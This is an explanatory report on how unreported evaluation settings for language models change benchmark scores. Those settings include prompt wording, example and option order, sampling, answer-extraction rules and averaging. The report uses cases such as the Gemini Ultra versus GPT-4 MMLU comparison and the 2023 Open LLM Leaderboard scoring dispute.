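# Underreporting of evaluation settings in published language model results

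## What has to be fixed before a language model can be given a test score?

A language model is a program that takes text and computes how likely each token, a word or fragment of a word, is to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT write replies by repeatedly picking a token, adding it to the text and running the model again. To find out what a model knows or how it behaves, researchers run it on a benchmark, a fixed collection of questions or tasks called items. The score is usually the percentage of items the model gets right.

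Developers publish benchmark scores in the report that accompanies a model's release, often called a system card or model card. Public leaderboards rank models by these scores, and regulators and safety researchers use some of them as evidence of whether a model could help with a cyberattack or will refuse a harmful request. Before a model can be scored, someone must decide how to word each question, which version of the model to run, and how to find the answer in its output, among other settings. Together, all the settings other than the benchmark's questions make up the evaluation configuration. Lambert, in the lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, treats a score as a property of the whole system, with the model as one component. Underreporting means publishing the score without enough of the configuration.

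### The text that goes in

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a widely used benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects. An invented question in its style is "Which gas do plants take in from the air for photosynthesis?" The options are A, oxygen; B, nitrogen; C, carbon dioxide; and D, helium. The right answer is C.

The dataset stores the question, the options and the position of the right one, but not the full text the model will receive. Software called the harness builds that text, known as the prompt, then calls the model, extracts answers and computes the score. The harness follows a prompt format, which is the wording, labels, spacing and order used to present an item. Formats for the same benchmark differ in small ways. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, an article by Hugging Face, the company that hosts many open models, compares the prompts from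 three MMLU programs. Two of the prompts open with a line naming the subject, and the third omits it. Two have "Question:" before the question, and one has "Choices:" above the options.

Many configurations also put solved items, called few-shot examples, before the item being scored to show the model a pattern to continue. "5-shot" means five examples and "zero-shot" means none. Besides the number of examples, the evaluator has to choose which items to use and what order to put them in.

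Chat models bring two more settings, the chat template and the system prompt. Developers train these models on conversations in which special markers show where each speaker's turn begins and ends, and a chat template is code that adds those markers to a prompt. A harness can apply the template or skip it. The main experiments in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), a multilingual test of everyday knowledge, did not use a template because some of the models had none. The system prompt is a standing instruction placed before the conversation. The one in *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), another multilingual evaluation, names the country the question comes from and requires the answer letter inside a pair of tags.

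### The model that runs

A product name can cover several fixed versions of a model, called snapshots. Providers sometimes point an old name at a new snapshot without notice, so Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, want the date of the run stated too. For models whose files anyone can download, the equivalent of a snapshot is a revision of the files.

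Many recent models can also write out their reasoning before they answer. The evaluator turns this reasoning mode on or off, or picks a level of effort, and the model's name may not show which setting was used. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) lists "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11" for both its reasoning and non-reasoning runs, so even a dated name may not identify the mode. It lists DeepSeek V3.2 under a separate name for each mode, but neither name includes a date.

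Temperature controls how often the software picks a next token other than the most likely one. At zero, it always picks the most likely token, which researchers call greedy decoding. At higher values, it picks less likely tokens more often, and two runs on the same test item can produce different answers. Top-k and top-p restrict the choice to the more likely tokens. Evaluators cannot always control these settings. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026), for example, reports that GPT-5 models expose no temperature setting.

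The token limit caps the length of the output. Its effect depends on the reasoning mode, since a model can use up the limit on reasoning and stop before it answers. In *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model, the model used as a grader spent its full limit of 8,000 tokens on reasoning for 21 long items and returned no verdict. The team graded those items again with a limit of 24,000.

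### Two ways to read an answer

A harness can get an answer out of a model by comparing probabilities or by letting the model write.

In probability-based answering the model writes nothing. The harness looks up how likely the model makes each option as a continuation of the prompt, and takes the likeliest option as the model's answer. If an option y consists of the tokens y₁ to yₘ and x is the prompt, the harness adds up logarithms:

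log P(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

The evaluator must also decide what counts as an option. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), written by maintainers of one of the most widely used harnesses, describes three variants. The harness can list the options in the prompt and compare only the letters A to D, list them and compare their full texts, or leave them out and compare the full texts as completions of the bare question.

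Comparing texts by their summed log-probabilities favours short options, because each extra token lowers the sum. Suppose that after the bare photosynthesis question a model gives "Oxygen" a probability of 0.35, "Carbon" 0.30, and "dioxide" after "Carbon" 0.95, with each word a single token. The probability of "Carbon dioxide" is then 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285. Its logarithm is −1.26, against −1.05 for "Oxygen", so the harness picks "Oxygen". If the harness divides each sum by the number of tokens, "Carbon dioxide" scores −0.63 and the harness picks it instead. Biderman and colleagues also describe dividing by length in bytes, and subtracting the log-probability that the option has without the question. All of these methods are in use, so readers of a paper that reports only "accuracy" cannot tell which one produced the number.

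In text-based answering, the model writes a reply and the harness applies answer extraction, a rule that turns the reply into a definite answer. The rule is often a search pattern. In *Introspective Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the pattern for multiple-choice benchmarks is the word "ANSWER" in capitals, followed by a colon and a letter from A to D. Extraction fails on some replies. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) sorts these into four kinds: replies that are off-format, name an option that was not offered, refuse to answer, or are cut short by the token limit. The evaluator must choose whether to count them as wrong, run them again or drop them.

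Biderman and colleagues argue that scoring written answers comes closer to how people use these models, while scoring probabilities allows a fair evaluation of weaker models and models not trained to follow instructions. Several commercial providers do not release the probabilities, so their models can only be scored on written answers.

### The same item, right and wrong

Here are two configurations for the photosynthesis item. The model, its replies and the numbers are invented.

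In the letter-probability configuration, the prompt contains five solved items, then the question with its four options, then "Answer:". The harness applies no chat template. It reads the probabilities of the next token, which are 0.41 for C, 0.33 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.05 for D. The correct answer, C, has the highest probability, so the model gets the mark.

In the written-answer configuration, the same snapshot receives the question zero-shot, inside its chat template, with an instruction to reason briefly and finish with "ANSWER:" and a letter. The temperature is zero and the limit is 200 tokens. The model writes, "A plant takes in carbon dioxide and gives off oxygen. The answer is C." The harness searches for "ANSWER:" in capitals with the colon and finds no match, so the model gets no mark.

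A different extraction rule would change the outcome again. A rule that takes the last standalone capital letter from A to D extracts C, while one that takes the first extracts the "A" in "A plant" and records the answer as oxygen.

The zero is misleading if the test is about biology, since the reply is plainly correct, but missing the required format is a real failure if another program has to read the model's replies. *INCLUDE-2.0* concedes that text-based answering may mix knowledge with skill at following instructions, and defends it because following the format is a minimal requirement for a modern model. That is a reasonable position, but readers can only take it into account if the paper includes the extraction rule.

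### From marks to a percentage

Multiple-choice items are easy to mark once the harness has extracted the answer letter. Open-ended replies need a person or an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's replies, to mark them. The judge has its own model snapshot, prompt, temperature and token limit.

A test score also depends on how results are averaged. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 items right in one subject and 150 of 300 in another. Its score is 60% if averaged over items and 70% if averaged over subjects. MMLU's official script averages over items.

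If the model attempts each item several times, the evaluator must also say how the attempts are combined. A model that solves a task in 30% of independent attempts will solve it at least once in five attempts about 83% of the time, so counting one success in five gives a much higher score than averaging the attempts. Using repeated attempts, better prompts, tools or more reasoning time to improve a model's results is called elicitation.

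Tasks with many steps, such as repairing software, also involve a scaffold, which is the program around the model that gives it tools, memory or several steps of work. The configuration includes the scaffold's version, its tools and its rule for when to stop.

### What counts as underreporting

A setting is underreported when a different value could have changed a mark, but a competent reader cannot work out the value from the publication and its appendices. Underreporting has three degrees. An absent setting appears nowhere. A vague setting is described in words that fit more than one value, such as "GPT-4" or "standard prompt". A code-only setting has an exact value, but it appears only in released code or configuration files.

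| Setting | Vague | Enough to run the test again |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt format | "standard prompt" | full text of a prompt, with spaces and line breaks |
| Few-shot examples | "few-shot" | the examples, in order |
| Chat template, system prompt | "default setup" | template on or off; wording of the system prompt |
| Snapshot | "GPT-4" | dated identifier or file revision; date of the run |
| Reasoning mode | "a reasoning model" | mode or effort level; any token budget |
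| Sampling | "greedy decoding" | temperature, top-k, top-p, token limit, attempts per item |
| Reading the answer | "accuracy" | strings compared and length correction, or extraction rule and treatment of unreadable replies |
| LLM judge | "graded by an LLM" | judge's snapshot, prompt and settings |
| Averaging | "mean score" | over items or subjects; how attempts combine |
| Scaffold | "an agent" | name, version, tools, stopping rule |

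Deciding whether a description is vague or adequate takes judgement. Moghadasi and Ghaderi grade papers on a scale of absent, partial and disclosed, and they give "greedy decoding" on its own only partial credit because it leaves out the token limit, the software that ran the model and how attempts are combined. Even careful reports leave something out. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a small study of how models handle questions that their reference material only partly covers, gives a dated model snapshot, the wording of the system prompt, five samples per case, the harness version and the dates of the runs. But it gives the temperature only as "default", so readers have to look up the value in the provider's documentation. If a provider offers no control over a setting, saying so is full disclosure.

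People disagree about whether settings given only in code are underreported. Moghadasi and Ghaderi read each paper together with its public repository, so they can give credit for a value that appears only in the repository. Biderman and colleagues go further and call released code essential, arguing that printed prompts are necessary but never sufficient because prose always drops details that the code keeps. But a repository can change after publication, and many people who rely on a score will never open it. Giving settings only in code is the mildest of the three degrees of underreporting and deserves a separate count.

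Selective reporting, which means running many tests and publishing only the best results, is a different fault from underreporting. *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) uses "runtime hacking" for picking the best inference settings after seeing the results, and "runtime hiding" for failing to disclose the settings. A laboratory that tries twenty prompts and publishes only the best one, with all its settings, has reported selectively, while one that runs a single prompt and forgets to publish it has underreported, though its score may be honest. Underreporting makes selective reporting harder to detect, because outsiders who cannot see the settings cannot check whether the laboratory tried many and picked the best.

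### Repeating a result and comparing two results

Readers want the settings so they can reproduce a score and compare it with others. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) defines reproducibility as whether someone else can rerun the evaluation behind a score, and comparability as whether scores from different setups or different parties can be compared directly. A rerun may not return the same percentage, because sampling varies, and it becomes impossible once a provider withdraws the model snapshot.

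A result can be repeatable without being comparable with other results, or the reverse. Suppose one paper tests a model with the letter-probability configuration above, another tests a second model with the written-answer configuration, and both report every setting. Anyone with access to the models can repeat both results, but the gap between the two scores is weak evidence of which model knows more biology. If a developer instead runs all its models through one private harness with the same settings, their scores are comparable with one another, but outsiders can't repeat them.

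*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which proposes a method for testing models on particular applications, gives a strict version of the condition, in which the thing under study must be the only intended difference between the two configurations. A weaker version would also allow differences in settings that do not affect the score, but identifying those settings requires changing them one at a time and measuring the effect.

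## How much do the wording, layout and examples in the prompt change the score?

The spread is the difference, in percentage points (pp), between a model's highest and lowest scores on the same items when only the prompt changes. Studies from 2021 to 2023 found spreads of tens of pp from prompt changes that did not alter the meaning of the questions. Spreads measured in 2026 range from 0.2 pp, for GPT-5 on a law-school entrance test, to more than 90 pp, for a small model sorting film reviews.

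### Searching for the best and worst format

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) introduces FormatSpread, a tool for measuring how much a score can change when only the layout of the prompt changes. The tool uses a grammar to generate prompt formats and searches for the best and worst of them.

The grammar represents a prompt as a series of fields. Each field has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon and a space, and a slot for the item's text. The grammar can change the separators, the characters that join one field to the next, and the capitals in the descriptors. In a list of options, it can also change the numbering (such as letters or Roman numerals) and the brackets around it. It never swaps a descriptor for a synonym, and extra rules exclude layouts that few people would write. Any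 two formats generated from the same original therefore mean the same thing. The few-shot examples and their order stay fixed, and the instruction changes only where it has to match the new option labels.

Scoring 320 formats on 1,000 items each would take 320,000 model calls per task. FormatSpread uses 40,000 and allocates them by Thompson sampling. It keeps a probability distribution over each format's true accuracy. In each round, it draws one random value from every distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new items, and updates that format's distribution.

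Suppose that after 20 items each, one format has 14 right answers and another has 6. With a uniform prior, their distributions are Beta(15, 7), with a mean of 0.68, and Beta(7, 15), with a mean of 0.32. A random draw from the weaker format's distribution will rarely be the highest, so that format gets few further calls. The program uses half its calls to find the best format and half to find the worst, and the second search starts with the results of the first. In a trial on 31 tasks with 51,200 calls each, this method came within 1 pp of the true spread, while dividing the calls equally among the formats came within 4 pp.

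Sclar and colleagues ran the search on 53 tasks, 34 classification and 19 multiple-choice. With one example in the prompt, LLaMA-2-70B, an open model from Meta, had a median spread of 17.1 pp. Its spread was at least 29.2 pp on a quarter of the tasks, and the largest was 87.6 pp. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 pp and a maximum of 56.2 pp. The two medians are not strictly comparable, because the team scored LLaMA by comparing probabilities and GPT-3.5 by matching the start of its written reply.

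In the paper's most extreme example, the model had to sort a short passage into one of four kinds of stereotype. Accuracy was 4.3% with a colon after "passage" and "answer", and 82.6% with a space instead. Guessing should give about 25%, so the colon probably pushed the model towards particular wrong labels.

These figures compare the best and worst of 320 formats, so they overstate the difference to expect when two laboratories each pick a reasonable one. The effect of a single small change, such as a different separator, is a better guide. Sclar and colleagues sampled 30 such changes per task and found that 11% moved accuracy by at least 5 pp when they scored by comparing probabilities, and 24% did when they matched written replies. Spread also depends on how many formats the researchers try, since an extra format can widen the range but never narrow it. Going from 10 formats to 20 should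 add at least 5 pp to the spread on about 17% of tasks, so a reader comparing spreads from two papers needs to know how many formats each one tried.

A format that suits one model may not suit another, so using a single format for all models does not make a comparison fair. Sclar and colleagues found that when one of LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 pp under one format, the other led by at least 2 pp under a different format with probability 0.14. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant on 1,000 items. They recommend that researchers report a range of scores over plausible formats, but accept that someone building a product can settle on one format that works.

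### The number, choice and order of examples

In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) studied how the order of few-shot examples affects the score. Their first experiment used four labelled examples from SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences that a model has to label positive or negative. They put the four examples in all 24 possible orders before the same test sentences, and scored four sizes of GPT-2, from 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and versions of GPT-3 with up to 175 billion.

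Some orders of the examples gave an accuracy above 85%, and others gave about 50%, which is chance level on a two-way task. The largest GPT-3 was much steadier on film reviews, with a mean of 93.9% and a standard deviation of 0.6 pp. Its size helped less on other tasks such as Subj, which asks whether a sentence is subjective or objective, where its mean was 71.2% and its standard deviation was 7.3 pp.

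Most of the bad orders made the model give the same label to far too many sentences. Lu and colleagues corrected the model's probabilities for this bias, which raised accuracy a lot, but accuracy still varied widely between orders. They also could not find an order that was good in general. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 but 51.6% with the 0.8-billion version. When they ranked the 24 orders by score for the smallest and largest GPT-3, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.05. An evaluator who copies a good order from a paper about one model has no reason to expect it to work on another.

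The team also devised a way to choose an order for the examples without extra labelled data. The model writes its own practice sentences and labels them under different orders, and the method keeps the orders that give the most even balance of labels. On film reviews, this raised the average accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 from 66.8% to 81.8%. Two papers could therefore use the same model and the same four examples, both report "4-shot", and differ by 15 percentage points because only one searched for a good order.

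Adding examples to the prompt raised the GPT-2 models' scores, but the scores still varied widely with the order of the examples, sometimes more than before. LLaMA-2-70B also remained sensitive to layout when given more examples. With five examples, its scores on a quarter of Sclar and colleagues' tasks differed by 31 percentage points or more between layouts.

This report has less evidence on the choice of examples. *Order Matters* (2025) tries to separate the effect of the evaluator's choice of examples from the effect of their order, and reports that strong examples often give weak results in a poor order. It also cites a 2021 finding by Zhao and colleagues that order alone could move GPT-3's accuracy by tens of points.

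Three 5-shot MMLU scores for Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro differ by up to 6.6 pp. Google reported 71.8%, while *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023), an independent test, got 65.22%. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, Mai and Liang got 70.0% using HELM, Stanford's open-source harness, with the same five examples per subject for every model they tested. The three teams may also have used different snapshots or different rules for reading the answers, so the prompt may not explain the whole gap. Across 25 models, Mai and Liang's scores ranged from 5.0 pp below the developers' reported scores to 1.8 pp above them.

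### The order of the answer options

Evaluators must also choose the order of the options in multiple-choice questions. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, tested GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT on five sets of questions. Knowing the correct answers, they reordered the options to find the arrangements that would most help and most hurt the model.

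On abstract algebra questions, GPT-4 scored 57% with the answer options in their original order, 27% with the most harmful orders and 80% with the most helpful. On a logical deduction task where it scored 92.3% with the original order, the gap between the most harmful and most helpful orders was still 13.1 percentage points. InstructGPT's gap on that task was 74.1 points. Adding few-shot examples did not reliably shrink these gaps.

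A normal benchmark run would not produce either extreme, because finding them requires the answer key. The experiment measures how many items a model can get right or wrong depending on the order of the options. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka think this happens when the model is uncertain between two or three options and is also biased towards certain positions. When they asked the models whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, the models answered yes for over 94% of the items that reordering could change. The order affected GPT-4 most when its top two options were first and last, and least when they were next to each other.

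*Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?* (2024) kept the correct answer in position D and swapped only the contents of A and B. The models' answers still changed significantly, and the accuracy gaps were larger for GPT-3.5-turbo than for GPT-4.

Shuffling the answer options can leave the total score almost unchanged even when many individual answers change. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools, with the options in both original and shuffled order. GPT-5 went from 98.8% to 98.7%. A 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its larger R1 model went from 56.7% to 57.5%, but 150 of its correct answers became wrong and 158 of its wrong answers became right. Ku attributes these changes to randomness in the small model's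 answers, since they went about equally in both directions. Whatever the cause, a stable total is weak evidence that a model would answer any particular question the same way again.

### Gemini Ultra against GPT-4

In December 2023 Google announced Gemini Ultra with a score of 90.04% on MMLU. Its blog post compared this with the 86.4% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4. Mai and Liang point out that the two models were tested under different conditions. GPT-4's score came from ordinary 5-shot prompting, while Gemini's came from a method that Google called uncertainty-routed chain-of-thought.

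In Google's method, the model replies to each item 32 times, writing out its reasoning, or chain of thought, each time. If enough of the replies agree, the program takes the majority answer. Otherwise it uses the model's single greedy answer. Google set the threshold for each model using a separate set of validation questions. The number 32 refers to replies per item, not examples in the prompt.

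An appendix to Google's technical report *Gemini* (2023) gives scores for both models under three methods. The 5-shot scores in this table come from Mai and Liang.

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 5-shot | 83.7% | 86.4% | GPT-4 by 2.7 pp |
| One greedy answer | 84.0% | 84.2% | GPT-4 by 0.2 pp |
| Majority of 32 reasoned replies | 85.0% | 87.3% | GPT-4 by 2.3 pp |
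| Uncertainty routing | 90.0% | 87.3% | Gemini by 2.7 pp |
| As announced: routing for Gemini, 5-shot for GPT-4 | 90.0% | 86.4% | Gemini by 3.6 pp |

GPT-4 leads under three of the four matched methods, but Gemini Ultra leads under the fourth. Routing added 5 percentage points to Gemini Ultra's majority-vote score and nothing to GPT-4's.

Google's comparison was unfair as announced. The routed and greedy rows are both fair comparisons, and Gemini wins the routed one. A laboratory that wants to know the most a model can do has reason to try an elaborate method on every model. The greedy row, where the models are almost level, is more relevant to someone who will ask each question once. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* left out repeated sampling because it costs much more and may not be feasible in many situations.

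Even the 5-shot row is uncertain. When Mai and Liang ran GPT-4 with their own 5-shot prompts, it scored 82.4%, 4 percentage points below OpenAI's figure. That difference is larger than the gap between the two models under any matched method.

### Are newer models less sensitive?

The models in those early studies are long out of date, so their figures are a poor guide to how much a score moves now. Scores for small open models can still move a great deal. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested ten instruction-tuned models of 1 to 7.6 billion parameters on five benchmarks, with 500 items per condition. They computed the spread over four versions of each prompt, which paraphrased the wording, reordered the instructions, added three examples or framed the task implicitly.

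On film reviews, the spread ranged from 2.8 pp for Qwen-2.5-3B to 91.6 pp for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that Ku tested on the LSAT. The median spread over the ten models was 28 pp on film reviews, 46 pp on sorting news stories by topic, and about 10 pp on the two multiple-choice benchmarks. Larger models did not reliably have smaller spreads. The correlation between size and spread ranged from −0.24 to 0.47 across the benchmarks and was never statistically significant. The sample was only ten models, all of them small, so the results don't show whether this holds for much larger models.

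The 91.6 pp spread needs some caution because part of it may come from the scoring. Karmakar and Chatterjee scored multiple-choice items from the first character of the reply, and a model that starts by reasoning does badly under that rule. Ku, using different questions, let the model finish its reasoning and then looked for the letter it had chosen. Ku gave the same DeepSeek model three very different prompts: a bare question, a long instruction to act as an expert LSAT teacher, and an order to reply with only a letter. Its accuracy was 56.7%, 57.9% and 56.6%.

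Ku's results for the large reasoning models are the best evidence that sensitivity to wording can be very small. Across the three prompts, GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8% on the 1,037 questions, and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8% and 98.0%. Ku also ran equivalence tests to check whether differences were reliably smaller than a chosen margin of 2 pp. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed all nine of their tests. The two small models passed none because their answers varied too much to rule out a larger difference.

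Noise on a small test set can easily look like sensitivity to the prompt, as Ku's results show. On the 77 questions of the newest published LSAT, a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters scored 53.2%, 59.7% and 70.1% under the three prompts, a statistically significant difference. On the 1,037 questions, it scored 63.2%, 61.7% and 62.7%, and the effect disappeared.

However, when a model already gets 98% of the questions right, there are few answers left for a prompt to change. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found larger effects on other tests. They altered the prompts of six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers, then recorded the largest drop in accuracy within each group of alterations. The figures below are averages over the six benchmarks, in percentage points.

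| Model | Typos, spacing and other word changes | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The drops in the typo column are more relevant to how models handle careless users than to evaluation settings, because no developer would put typos in a benchmark prompt. Layout and paraphrase are closer to choices that evaluators make. On those tests, Claude Opus 4.5 lost less than 2 pp at worst, while GPT-5 lost 5.7 pp on its worst paraphrase. Each figure is a worst case from a single run per condition, so some of the drop may be due to chance.

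GPT-5 looks far less stable in Romanou and colleagues' tests than on the LSAT. They ran it with minimal reasoning, which they say may understate its ability. Reasoning may well make a model steadier, but their check supports this only weakly. When they had Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step, its average drop under the most damaging word changes shrank from 2.79 to 2.38 pp. Harder questions and different kinds of alteration could also explain the gap between the two studies.

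Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports how much the prompt changes the scores of three open reasoning models on difficult science, general-knowledge and mathematics benchmarks, where scores are not near the ceiling. The team varied the wording, the level of detail in the instructions, the position of the problem and the answer format. They averaged eight runs per prompt, which removes much of the random noise, and found standard deviations across prompts of 0.31 to 1.91 pp. The largest was for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B on the science questions, where a prompt one standard deviation above the mean would score 3.8 pp higher than a prompt one standard deviation below it.

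Some prompt changes barely affect scores, even for small models. Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, added the irrelevant label "(Score: 10/10)" to the end of each question. The average accuracy of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters changed by no more than 0.4 pp on any of four benchmarks. They then tried the label with three different scores in it, on models of up to 72 billion parameters, and the spread was at most 1.10 pp, or 11 of the 1,000 questions used per benchmark. The label left the instruction, options and layout unchanged, so these results cannot show that the same models' scores would stay stable with a new separator.

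The studies suggest that models remain sensitive to changes in the prompt when they are unsure of the answer. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found that the score gap between the best and worst option orders rose with the model's error rate. That would help explain why large reasoning models' scores barely change on an exam they have almost mastered. Small models remain sensitive, particularly in classification, where they have to match an arbitrary set of labels.

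Prompt wording also seems to affect how well models judge quality. In *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025), a language model rated the research quality of 2,870 journal articles. The correlation between its ratings and the reference scores ranged from 0.176 to 0.279 across prompts with the same meaning. The differences were much smaller when the prompt asked for fractional scores.

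Even a small effect can change a ranking when the models' scores are close together. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compares 15 models under three prompts, from generic to specific. The average overall score rose only from 0.673 to 0.694, while the best and worst models were 0.242 apart, but some models moved by up to seven places. Most of the movement was in the middle of the table, where a change of 0.01 or 0.02 is enough to pass several other models. The strong and weak groups stayed apart under every prompt. Similarly, Romanou and colleagues found that the order of their six open models changed in 63% of cases after a single alteration to the prompt. A reader who does not know the prompt can still trust a gap of 20 points between two large reasoning models, but a gap of one or two points could come from the prompt alone.

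## How much do answer extraction and scoring rules change the score?

Two harnesses can send a model nearly the same prompt and still report scores 15 percentage points apart, because they use different rules to choose its answer. The best-documented case is a 2023 dispute over MMLU scores.

### Three programs for one benchmark

Hugging Face's now-archived Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, took its MMLU scores from evaluation software written by EleutherAI. Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower there than in Meta's own paper, and the Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon-40B ranked above the larger LLaMA-65B. In a leaderboard discussion thread, *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, one user suspected that Falcon's lead came from the scoring. Meta had used different software, adapted from the code released by the Berkeley researchers who created MMLU, and Stanford's HELM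 contained a third implementation. Hugging Face then ran all three on the same eight models.

Each program put five solved examples before the question, and the prompts differed only in small details of layout. The rules for choosing the answer differed more. The original code compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D as the next token and took the highest, even if other tokens were more probable. HELM took the most probable token in the model's whole vocabulary, so a model got no mark if that token was not the right letter, even if it ranked the right letter above the other three. The January 2023 version of EleutherAI's harness compared the probabilities of four complete answers, each consisting of an option's letter and text.

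An invented example shows how the rules can disagree on the photosynthesis question, where the right answer is C, carbon dioxide. Suppose the model gives the next token "Carbon" a probability of 0.25, "C" 0.20, "A" 0.15, and every other token less than 0.15. The original code picks C and marks the model right. HELM picks "Carbon", which is not a letter, and marks the model wrong. Suppose also that the probability of "carbon dioxide" after "C" is 0.72, and the probability of "oxygen" after "A" is 0.98. EleutherAI's harness gets 0.20 × 0.72 = 0.144 for C and 0.15 × 0.98 = 0.147 for A, so it picks A and marks the model wrong.

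Hugging Face's scores for the eight models are below, in percent, with each model's rank in brackets.

| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 (1) | 63.7 (1) | 48.8 (2) |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 (2) | 58.3 (2) | 45.7 (3) |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 (3) | 57.1 (3) | 52.7 (1) |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 (4) | 47.1 (4) | 37.7 (4) |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 (5) | 33.9 (5) | 34.2 (6) |
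| RedPajama 7B | 26.9 (6) | 27.5 (7) | 34.0 (7) |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 (7) | 25.6 (8) | 33.3 (8) |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 (8) | 27.8 (6) | 35.0 (5) |

The original code and HELM agree to within 2.4 pp on every model. EleutherAI's harness scored LLaMA-65B 14.8 pp lower than the original code did and Falcon-7B 9.6 pp higher, and Falcon-40B rose from third place to first. The eight models' scores spanned 19 pp under the harness, compared with 38 pp under the original code. The weakest models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing under the original code, but about 33% under the harness. Scoring the option texts may have helped them, since a model can give the right text a high probability without having learned to answer with a letter.

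Users in the thread traced part of LLaMA's deficit to a fault in how the harness split text into tokens, so the scoring rule was not the only cause. One user estimated that the fault lowered the scores of LLaMA-based models by about 5 points on average. The fault seemed to affect only those models, but the other four models' scores also moved, by 3 to 10 pp.

Contributors then changed EleutherAI's harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face recomputed the leaderboard. Hugging Face did not claim that the original rule was the best one, and worried that limiting the choice to four letters might help weak models too much. HELM has since switched to reading the letter from the model's written reply. Claude 3 replied in full sentences, so Mai and Liang had to add an instruction, for that model only, to answer with a single letter.

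A mismatch between the prompt and the scoring rule can distort the score far more. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a book of measurements on open models, scored Qwen3-14B on 1,000 MMLU questions in four ways. Two methods that read written answers and one that compared letter probabilities after a plain prompt gave scores between 75.2% and 77.2%. Comparing letter probabilities after a prompt wrapped in the chat template gave 21.1%, which is below chance. That rule assumed the reply would start with the answer letter, which was not reliably true with the template. The gap between reading written answers and comparing probabilities after a templated prompt was 12.6 pp for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 pp for Mistral-7B, so readers cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

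### Reading the answer out of a written reply

Karmakar and Chatterjee tested five small models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and scored only the first character of each reply. Accuracy averaged 79.6% over four prompts that did not ask for reasoning. It fell to 14.2% with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, because the replies opened with words such as "Let" or "The" instead of the answer.

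They then rescored the same replies in two other ways. Searching for phrases such as "the correct answer is" brought the average to 75.5%. Having each model continue its own reply with a single letter after "Final answer:" brought it to 80.8%. The extraction rule had therefore caused almost all of the drop.

Search patterns work better than taking the first character, but sensible patterns can still give different scores. Verma had Qwen3-8B answer the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, and scored the same replies in three ways. Taking the last number in each reply gave 90.4%. Requiring a number straight after the marker "####" gave 87.9%, because some replies had their final value elsewhere. A looser rule that looked for equals signs and phrases such as "answer is" gave 54.6%, because it often picked up a number from the middle of the working.

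The choice of extraction rule can also change which model ranks first. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, tested five reasoning models on MMLU with five extraction rules. Qwen3-8B led under two of the rules and Qwen3-14B under two others, both ahead of the larger Qwen3-32B. In one reply, the rule that takes the last single capital letter extracted the "C" from a unit of measurement as the answer.

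Jo and colleagues propose replacing the patterns with a second prompt, which contains the model's own reasoning followed by "Answer:", and taking the answer from the short response. Scores were 1.2 to 5.0 pp higher than with the best pattern for each model, and the three Qwen3 models ranked in order of size. That ordering is weak support for the method, since a larger model need not be better at MMLU. The team also read 300 replies on which the two methods disagreed and found stronger evidence, as the second response matched the human reading far more often. However, the method requires another call to the model, which can give a different answer from the one it had already stated.

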